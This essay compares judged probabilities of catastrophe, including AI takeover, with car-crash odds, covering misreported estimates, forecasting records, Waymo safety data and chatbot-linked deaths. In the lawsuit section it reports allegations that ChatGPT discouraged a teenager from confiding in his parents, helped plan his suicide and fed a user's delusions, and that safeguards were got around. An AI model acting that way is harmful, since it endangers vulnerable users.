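In the collider dispute, physicists could use the survival of the Moon and the stars to set limits on the risk. There is no such record for nuclear war, engineered diseases or an AI takeover, so any figure for them is a judged probability, which rests mainly on someone's reasoning. In 2016 the national press printed a number that was not even a judgment alongside American crash statistics.

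### How an assumption became an estimate

The number came from the *Stern Review* (2006), a study of the economics of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The cost of cutting emissions falls on people alive now, while most of the benefit comes much later, so Stern had to decide how much weight to give the welfare of future generations. Many economists give it less weight the further away it is. The yearly rate at which the weight shrinks is the pure time discount rate. Stern thought the only sound ethical reason for shrinking it at all was that those generations might never exist. If the world has the same small chance δ of ending each year, welfare t years from now gets a weight of

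e^(−δt)

which is also the chance that humanity lasts that long.

Stern settled on a δ of 0.1 percent a year, and showed what this rate and some higher ones would imply.

| Discount rate per year | Chance of extinction within 10 years | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1.5% | 13.9% | 77.7% |

The table was an argument against high discount rates, since hardly anyone believes that humanity has a 78 percent chance of dying out within a century. Stern wrote that even the 9.5 percent "seems high", because at that rate it would be remarkable that humans had lasted this long. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years, roughly the age of agriculture, is about 1 in 22,000. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in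 870,000, although that limit doesn't cover nuclear weapons or other dangers our ancestors never faced.

A high value was the cautious choice for Stern's purpose, because discounting the future more heavily weakens the case for cutting emissions, but it is the alarming choice in a claim about how likely people are to die. Rowe and Beard (2018) warn about this kind of borrowing in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. They distinguish probabilities used "in context", to decide how to spend money on reducing a risk, from those used "out of context", for example to set a discount rate.

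*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) took up Stern's number ten years later. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worked at two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Global Challenges Foundation published the report. As Sandman recounts in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the report's text had Stern "suggesting" a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. A full-page pull-quote repeated this and added that, "if this estimate is correct", a typical person is more than five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Elsewhere, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made clear that nobody can estimate the yearly risk robustly.

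On April 29, 2016, *The Atlantic* published Meyer's *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016). Its subtitle repeated the comparison from the pull-quote but left out the "if". In the article, Meyer wrote that Stern had "estimated" the risk. Five days later, in *Fortune*, Geier's *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (2016) attributed the claim to the *Stern Review* using the verb "believe".

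A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that Stern had only assumed the number. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) describes the critic as a mathematician who called the Future of Humanity Institute "very confused re: the future of humanity". The Global Priorities Project accepted the criticism and linked to it in an errata notice. *The Atlantic* revised the article and admitted in a note that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". Sandman noticed that the note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" per year, which is ten times too high.

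Sandman recalls a similar mix-up from 2004. A health economist at the CDC fed assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer program and got a range of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. Journalists reported this range as the number of deaths the CDC "predicted" from bird flu.

### Which steps were sound

Most of the arithmetic in 2016 was correct. A risk of 0.1 percent a year compounds over a century to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. Meyer gave an American's chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 a year and 1 in 120 over a lifetime, which fits the National Safety Council's method of dividing the annual odds by life expectancy. Treating the chance of extinction as each person's chance of dying in it was also right, since extinction by definition kills everyone.

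The size of the ratio, though, depends on which periods and which people the writer compares.

| Comparison | Extinction | Car crash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, Americans | 0.1% | 0.0106% | 9.4 |
| 78 years, Americans | 7.5% | 0.83% | 9.0 |
| A century of extinction risk, a lifetime of crash risk | 9.5% | 0.83% | 11.4 |
| One year, world population | 0.1% | about 0.017% | between 5 and 6 |

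The last row uses the World Health Organization's estimate at the time of about 1.25 million road deaths a year worldwide. The phrase "more than five times" is probably based on this worldwide figure, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues were writing about "a typical person". Meyer changed "a typical person" to "the average American", for whom the ratio would have been about nine. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* put the ratio at "at least 9.5 times", close to the yearly ratio. Newser's *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash* reached "nearly 12 times" by comparing a century with a lifetime. Geier wrongly converted 1 in 120 to 1.2 percent instead of 0.83 percent.

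Newser also defined a "human extinction event" as one that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used that threshold for a global catastrophe, while Stern's number was for actual extinction. An event with a 0.1 percent yearly chance would give each person a 0.1 percent yearly risk of death if it killed everyone, but only 0.01 percent if it killed exactly a tenth of the population, which is slightly below the risk of a fatal crash.

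The serious mistake came before any of this arithmetic, when Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treated an assumption as evidence about the world. A rough check might have caught it. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year from all causes, so a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction would raise the average American's chance of dying that year by about a ninth. Anyone who believes that needs an argument for it, and Stern hadn't offered one. The correction removed the reason for thinking that extinction is more likely than a car crash to kill someone, but it did not show that extinction is less likely to.

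### The case for putting both in one table

Some people would print a forecaster's carefully considered probability of a catastrophe beside the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. They argue that both numbers measure the same thing, how likely something is to kill someone, and that both are beliefs about the future.

The crash figure assumes that 2024's death rates will last a lifetime, so it is more than a plain count. The same assumption in 1979 would have been badly wrong about deaths from drug poisoning. On this view, a mortality table and a judged probability differ in how reliable they are, but only by degree.

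Another argument is that an uncertain estimate isn't known to be too high or too low. A forecaster who thought 5 percent was too high would say 3 percent instead. Governments also have to divide money between preventing nuclear war and preventing ordinary accidents, even if they refuse to compare the two risks.

Part of the disagreement is about what a probability is. Rowe and Beard describe two views. For a frequentist, a probability is how often something has happened under given conditions, so an AI takeover has no probability. For a Bayesian, it is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. Nearly all researchers who study existential risk accept the Bayesian view, but some public health officials still prefer the frequentist one.

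The Bayesians seem right that the two numbers mean the same thing, because a person deciding what to worry about needs degrees of belief and has to turn a death count into one before using it. But there is far more evidence for the crash figure. Crash deaths per person fell by 44 percent between 1975 and 2024, so a 1975 forecast that the rate would stay constant would have been off by less than a factor of two. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

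### Error bars on a probability

Error bars on a count of deaths show how much the count could vary by chance. They could also be added to a judged probability to show that it is the weaker number, but their meaning is less clear for an event that will either happen once or not at all.

A forecaster might give a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, with a range from 0.5 to 50 percent. Opponents of error bars argue that a single probability already expresses the uncertainty. In their view, a forecaster who finds 0.5, 5 and 50 percent equally plausible should give the average, 18.5 percent. Researchers also have no agreed way to calculate such a range, so it can make a guess look more rigorous than it is.

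Supporters of error bars want to show how much evidence supports an estimate, which the average alone leaves out. For example, one coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, while another has never been tossed and every possible bias is equally plausible. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent for both coins, so they are equivalent for a single bet. If each coin then came up heads ten times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss would rise to 50.5 percent for the first coin and 92 percent for the second.

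A judged probability of catastrophe is much more like the untested coin. This doesn't affect a choice someone has to make today using the best available number, but it matters a lot to someone deciding whether to wait for more research, or whether to repeat last year's estimate.

A range is worth giving if the writer explains what it represents. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "0.5 to 50 percent" shows how much a group of people disagree or how much one forecaster expects to change their estimate after another month of study.

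Readers can misuse even a well-explained range. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 percent, with 90 percent confidence. They worry that people will conclude from such a wide range that too little is known to act, when an upper end of 7 percent is a reason to pay more attention. Officials and journalists also tend to replace a range with its midpoint or one of its ends.

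### The spread of estimates

The next table gives estimates for AI, except for one row that covers all causes together. Axios collected the estimates from individual people in September 2026 under the label "p(doom)", slang for a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The bottom two rows are from a 2022 forecasting tournament, as summarised by the Longterm Wiki.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
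|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | 99.99% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, middle half 14–50% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | About 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
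| Experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, gave no number but told people to expect something "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Some of this spread comes from who is answering. The summit was for leaders in the field of existential risk, most of whom had presumably decided that the danger was large before they entered it. People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it, and would not have attended. Even so, the attendees' answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

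An average can also hide a split. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) mentions a survey in which Severin Field found that 111 AI experts fell into two groups. Broadly, one group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may not be able to control. If half of a group put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other half put it at 50 percent, the mean would be 25.5 percent, which nobody in the group believes. The 3 percent in the headline is a share of researchers, not a chance of catastrophe, though the two could easily be confused.

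The outcomes also differ, because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Comparing the summit's 25 percent directly with the 1 in 101 chance of dying in a car crash would therefore count people who survive but lose control of their future as dead.

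Small changes in wording also seem to change the answers. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disempowerment was 5 percent. When the question specified that this would happen through humans failing to control AI, the median was 10 percent, even though the more specific event cannot be more likely than the general one. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap, but then the result depends heavily on who was asked which question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

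Listeners may also misunderstand what a forecaster means. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "10 percent" inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most people hear it as they would hear a 10 percent chance that their plane will crash. They are right to do so if the researcher would bet at those odds, but the number does not belong in a table of probabilities if it only means "I don't know, but it could happen".

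### What is known about the forecasters' accuracy

A record of past success helps people decide whose ordinary forecasts to trust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was partly meant to build such a record for forecasts of catastrophes. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament's two groups of participants as experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who had a good record of predicting short-term events. They argued for months, but their estimates of AI risk barely converged, and the experts' median estimate ended up about eight times the superforecasters'.

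By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored the 169 participants on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the experts had assigned the outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

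Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the experts' higher estimates of extinction are not necessarily the better ones. Experts were further off than superforecasters on some climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no meaningful correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

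The AI results still give superforecasters a reason to raise a low estimate if it depended on AI progressing slowly. They matter less for someone who expected rapid progress but thought people would keep control.

Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, which is in effect the assumption behind the National Safety Council's lifetime odds. The assumption did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. It would also have scored perfectly on every question about extinction so far, but it would fail in the one case that mattered, if extinction happened. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's number.

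More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Those answers may show whether people who forecast well over eight years agree about the longer-term risks, but they cannot directly test a forecast of extinction. For that reason, *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, describes the subject as one of "deep uncertainty".

### Stating the comparison fairly

A death count and a judged probability can appear in the same table if the table also shows where each came from. To interpret a judged probability, readers need to know the outcome, the deadline, who answered, how they were chosen, and a range and what it represents. Leaving out any of these makes the probability look more like a count than it is.

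The qualification has to be in the same sentence as the number. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had put their doubts on other pages in 2016, and those doubts did not reach *The Atlantic*. Even the "if" at the start of the pull-quote's second sentence was lost as soon as somebody shortened it. A fair version for AI might read:

At 2024 death rates, about 1 in 101 Americans will die in a motor vehicle crash. No such count exists for AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Neither group has since proved more accurate.

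This is clumsier than "five times as likely", but it shows that experts and superforecasters disagree about which risk is larger. When they answered, 2100 was 78 years away, close to the 79 years in the crash figure. The experts' median is three times the risk of a fatal crash, and the superforecasters' median is less than half of it.

A writer who doesn't want to choose between forecasters can instead state how likely extinction would have to be to exceed the risk of dying in a crash. For an average American newborn, that threshold is about 1 percent over the next 79 years, or roughly 1 in 8,000 a year. It can be calculated from the crash data alone, and readers can compare it with their own estimate of extinction risk.

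## Present-day harm from AI and other everyday technology

The risk from driverless cars, unlike the risk of an AI catastrophe, can be estimated from past crashes. Operators must report crashes to the federal government, and police keep similar records for human drivers. The risk from chatbots is harder to estimate because people disagree about which deaths chatbots caused, and there is no agreed way to measure exposure.

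### Driverless cars per mile

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, and that its own rate was 82 percent lower. The figures in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo gives.

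| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

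*Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits serious-injury crashes, where the human rate is about 19 times Waymo's. For all injury crashes, the human rate is 5.6 times Waymo's. The serious-injury figure rests on only three Waymo crashes. A count of three is plausible if the expected number was anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

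Waymo compares its cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32 percent. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

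*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked the result with a different method. The researchers reviewed federal crash reports on driverless and supervised cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met this standard. Many of the rest were trivial, since companies had to report almost any contact. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met the standard in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places.

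IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an early study by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, had found it 80 percent lower. The figure therefore barely changed with a different method and nearly 40 times the mileage. Results for police-reportable crashes were less consistent, with Waymo's rate 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the estimate is based on few crashes.

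One criticism is that a robotaxi often has nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo concedes that this explains part of the benefit, but points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it leaves unclear how much of the benefit comes from empty cars.

Another problem is that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Suppose a tenth of drivers crash ten times as often as the rest. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of the careful drivers, so a car with a crash rate 82 percent below the average is only 66 percent below theirs. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers on the road. The nearest substitute is an insurance study over 25 million miles,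 in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent-model cars.

The comparison also misses some harm. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, because police data don't list such vehicles. In October 2025, a Waymo strayed onto a freeway it was not qualified to use and stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The 82 percent figure does not include this crash, which happened on a freeway and involved no contact with the Waymo. It also does not include delays, such as when a Waymo blocked an ambulance for two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge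 Today.

Still, the same review supports the general picture. Of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, 48 involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind. Excluding cases of stopping in a bad place, fault was mixed or unclear in only four.

These results cover one company. Others have to report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody outside can work out their rates.

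### What the record says about deaths

By the federal count, crashes on American roads killed 1.19 people per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. At that rate, about three people would have died if human drivers had covered Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, an SUV ran at high speed into a line of cars at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls this the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider into the path of another car. According to the federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was moving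 at 8 miles an hour and yielding to a pedestrian.

A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the June cutoff and outside the five cities. A car struck a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Neither of the first two crashes appears to have been the Waymo's fault. But leaving them out would be unfair unless the human figures also left out crashes where the driver wasn't at fault, such as being hit while waiting at a light.

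Two deaths, where human drivers would be expected to have three, are very weak evidence either way. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over this distance 37 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval around Waymo's rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so its cars could be 13 times safer than human drivers or more than twice as deadly. The human figure of three is also rough, partly because it comes from all American roads. It also counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the human figure would be higher than three if it were counted the same way.

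The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, saw this problem coming in 2016. If the death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). To be 95 percent confident that a fleet is safer than human drivers, that chance has to fall to 5 percent at the human rate:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = 3.0 / r

RAND used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles with no deaths. The 2024 rate gives about 250 million. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* rounds the human rate to one fatal crash per 100 million miles and gets 300 million.

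Waymo has now driven roughly the distance RAND asked for, but that distance assumes no deaths, and there have been deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars. The same test requires about 530 million miles if there have been two deaths, and about 650 million if there have been three. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately. Its cars are probably also less deadly than human drivers, but this is an inference from their serious-injury record, based on how much serious-injury and fatal crashes have in common.

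### Why 82 percent does not change 1 in 101 to 1 in 561

The National Safety Council's lifetime odds of 1 in 101 describe one person's risk of death on every kind of road, including as a pedestrian or on a motorcycle. The 82 percent reduction for driverless cars is in injury crashes per mile on city streets, for everyone in the crash, so it can't be used to lower the lifetime odds to 1 in 561.

Even if deaths did fall by 82 percent, most of a person's risk would remain. People riding in passenger vehicles made up 58 percent of crash deaths in 2024, according to IIHS. Someone who moved a tenth of their car travel into robotaxis would cut their risk as a passenger-vehicle occupant by 8.2 percent, and their lifetime odds would go from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 106. Moving all of it would give 1 in 193. The risk they face from other people's cars when walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle would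 fall only if other people changed how they travel.

### Slotkin's double standard

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin thinks the public has the comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers backwards. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut that darkened a third of San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025. Waymos treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but some asked remote staff for confirmation, and the staff could not keep up. Cars sat in the intersections with their lights blinking. The story made the news, although nobody was hurt and the cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections. Slotkin writes that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day without making the news.

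Slotkin's explanation is that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average. They therefore expect a self-driving car to drive as well as they think they do, and people die because of the delay this causes.

The number 115 supports this argument less than it seems to. Americans drive about 9 billion miles a day, while Waymo was driving about half a million a day at the end of 2025. Human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have killed someone about once every five or six months, so a day without a death in a Waymo would be likely even if the cars were no safer than human drivers. The per-mile injury figures, which Slotkin also cites, properly support the argument.

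Drivers are also less mistaken about their own safety than they would have to be for the argument to hold. Most can easily have a lower crash risk than the mean, because a minority of dangerous drivers raises it, although most cannot be safer than the median driver. Speeding alone was a factor in 29 percent of crash deaths in 2024. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit is right to discount the 82 percent somewhat, though probably not to zero.

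Another reason to watch self-driving cars more closely than human drivers is that cars running the same software can fail together, while people make their mistakes separately. A good average safety record per mile gives little warning of such a failure. The San Francisco power cut was a mild example. In Wuhan in April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over the city at once, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

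Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, raises a different objection, that even if the technology proves safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Waymo replies that cities can do both, since private money pays for the cars. It also cites a later RAND study that found that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Slotkin seems right that waiting for perfection would allow preventable harm, at least for cars with a record like Waymo's. The argument doesn't apply to companies that won't publish their mileage.

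### Distress among chatbot users

In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

That figure measures how many troubled people use ChatGPT, and it would be high for any service that a tenth of the world uses. By the same measure, close to 100 percent of a crisis line's callers would count. The figure combines people whom the chatbot steered towards help, people it had no effect on, and people it may have made worse.

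It is hard to say whether 0.15 percent is unusual. In a federal survey for 2023, 1.4 percent of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure covers a year and ChatGPT's covers a week, so comparing them requires knowing how long the planning lasts. If those adults were planning suicide for five or six weeks of the year on average, about 0.15 percent of all adults would be doing so in any one week, the same share as on ChatGPT. If the average were two weeks, ChatGPT's share would be nearly three times the population's. Over a year, the share of ChatGPT users could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8 percent, if they are always different people.

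A fair comparison would need people of the same ages in the same countries, over the same week, with the same definition of planning. It would also have to account for disclosure, since some people tell a chatbot things they would never tell a survey, and others tell it nothing. Even a low rate of false detections matters when the thing detected is this rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary users, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.15 percent.

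OpenAI also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91 percent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. These results come closer to measuring harm than the 0.15 percent does, because they reflect how the chatbot responds. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the remaining 9 percent is not a failure rate for ordinary use, but the change between versions is still evidence about the product's behavior.

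### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

American lawsuits filed by the end of 2025 blamed chatbots for at least nine deaths. Two of the dead were teenagers who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and died in 2023 and 2024. The other seven deaths involved ChatGPT and happened in 2025. Six were suicides. The seventh was that of an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, who then took his own life and is one of the six. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions.

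The Council calculates lifetime odds by dividing about 4.3 million by a year's deaths. Seven deaths would give odds of about 1 in 610,000, a risk some 6,000 times smaller than that of dying in a car crash. The Council would not publish that figure under its 20-death rule. It also could not list these deaths separately, because death certificates have no code for chatbot involvement. Its lifetime odds for suicide, 1 in 88, already include deaths of this kind.

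The estimate of 1 in 610,000 is based on a small number of deaths, but a bigger problem is that it applies the 2025 rate to the next 79 years. That rate is a poor guide to such a long period because AI systems and how people use them have changed every year since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022.

The parties also disagree about what caused the deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, say that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. OpenAI responds that he was suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that it told him to seek help more than 100 times. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases, which leaves the question of cause open in those cases. After a fatal car crash, people may dispute who was at fault, but hardly ever whether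 a car was involved in the death.

Other deaths have gone unreported, because a family may never see the conversations, or may see them and not sue. The possible error is large in both directions. If a third of the roughly 48,900 Americans who die by suicide each year had used a chatbot, about 16,000 deaths a year would follow chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. If chatbots raised the risk among those users by 1 percent, they would cause about 160 deaths a year, more than 20 times the number in the lawsuits, and the lifetime odds would be about 1 in 27,000. If they lowered the risk by 1 percent, they would prevent about as many. Neither change would be visible in the national total, which varies by more than that through chance alone.

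So a count of lawsuits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm. Better evidence would come from following similar people who do and do not use chatbots, or from comparing outcomes before and after a company changes how its model responds. Researchers would also have to choose a unit of exposure, which can affect the trend they see. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported driverless-car incidents stayed almost flat from 2014 to 2025, while incidents per mile in California drifted down over the four years with mileage data, although neither trend was distinguishable from chance. For chatbots, the unit could be users, hours, messages or conversations about suicide, and a rate could rise on one of these while it fell on another.

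### Battery fires as a control case

We can do the same calculation for electric bikes and scooters, which have nothing to do with AI and whose harm is easier to document. Their lithium-ion batteries sometimes catch fire while charging. New York City's fire department investigates these fires and reported 18 deaths in 2023 and 6 in 2024 from lithium-ion batteries of all kinds.

With about 8.4 million residents and the Council's 79-year lifetime, the formula gives a New Yorker lifetime odds of about 1 in 5,900 based on 2023 and 1 in 18,000 based on 2024. Each year had fewer than 20 deaths, so under its own rule the Council would not publish either estimate. Deaths fell by two thirds between the two years, even though the number of fires rose slightly, from 268 to 277.

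Part of the problem with the chatbot figure is therefore common to any new and rare hazard, because few deaths and changing use are enough to make lifetime odds useless. Battery deaths don't raise the same dispute about cause, though. An investigator can usually find the burnt battery, and a person asleep two floors above would not have died that night without it. The city did not need lifetime odds or a stable rate to act on 18 deaths by requiring certified batteries and warning people about charging them.

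### Replaced risk and added risk

A robotaxi ride usually takes the place of another journey, so the risk that matters is the difference between the two. Other technologies bring a risk on top of those people already run. Many do some of each:

change in harm = replaced use × (new rate − old rate) + extra use × new rate

By Waymo's injury figures, replacing a million human-driven miles prevents about 3.1 injury crashes, and a million extra miles adds about 0.67, so the benefit disappears once there are 4.6 extra miles for every mile replaced. How much total driving would have to grow to reach that point depends on how much of it robotaxis replace. If they replaced 1 percent of a city's driving, extra miles equal to 4.6 percent of the total would be enough. If they replaced all of it, traffic would have to grow more than fivefold. Waymo's claim that its service would have to increase all driving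 by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes therefore can't be right in general. Its overall conclusion probably still holds, because 4.6 extra miles for each mile replaced is a lot.

Miles driven without a passenger reduce a robotaxi's safety advantage over a private car. If 40 percent of a robotaxi's miles were empty, its injury crash rate per mile with a passenger would be 30 percent of a private car's rate per mile, instead of 18 percent. Passengers who used to take the subway rather than a car are probably less safe in a robotaxi, however well it drives.

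Waymo is also hard to judge by a city's totals for the same reason. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that San Francisco had 26 crash deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, and that injuries rose by 2.6 percent, from 2,896 to 2,907. (One of those numbers must be wrong, since that is a rise of 0.4 percent.) At the national rate, human drivers would have had about one death in all the miles Waymo has driven in the Bay Area, so the city's death count could not have shown a benefit. Waymo's "841 fewer" injury crashes is a comparison with human drivers covering the same miles. If some of those miles would not otherwise have been driven, a city's total will fall by less than that comparison implies, or not at all.

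The rate of harm without chatbots is mostly unknown. A person who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning might otherwise have called a friend, searched the web, or told nobody. Talking to the chatbot may well be riskier than calling a friend, but it may be safer than telling nobody. Until someone measures what people do without chatbots, it is uncertain whether chatbots raise or lower the risk.

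How batteries change risk depends on whose risk it is. A courier who switches from a moped to an electric bike replaces one danger on the road with another and adds a small risk of fire at home, while the neighbours upstairs are exposed only to the added fire risk.

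## The claim that AI is more likely to kill you than a car crash

Driverless cars and chatbots kill very few people compared with the 42,789 who died in American motor vehicle crashes in 2024. People who call AI the greater danger are therefore talking about future systems, and usually about an AI takeover.

The claim that AI is more likely to kill you than a car crash is easy to confuse with the claim that AI is more likely to kill you than anything else. For an American newborn, the first claim is true if the chance of being killed by AI is above about 1 percent. For the second to be true, that chance must also exceed the chance of dying from heart disease, which is about 19 percent. Someone who puts the chance of being killed by AI at 5 percent should accept the first claim and reject the second.

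### Who has made the claim

The Australian politician Andrew Leigh compared catastrophes with car crashes in his 2021 book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* According to the publisher's blurb, a typical American has a 1 in 6 chance of dying in a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, bioterrorism or out-of-control AI. The blurb calls this "fifteen times more likely than a fatal car crash", which implies a crash risk of 1 in 90.

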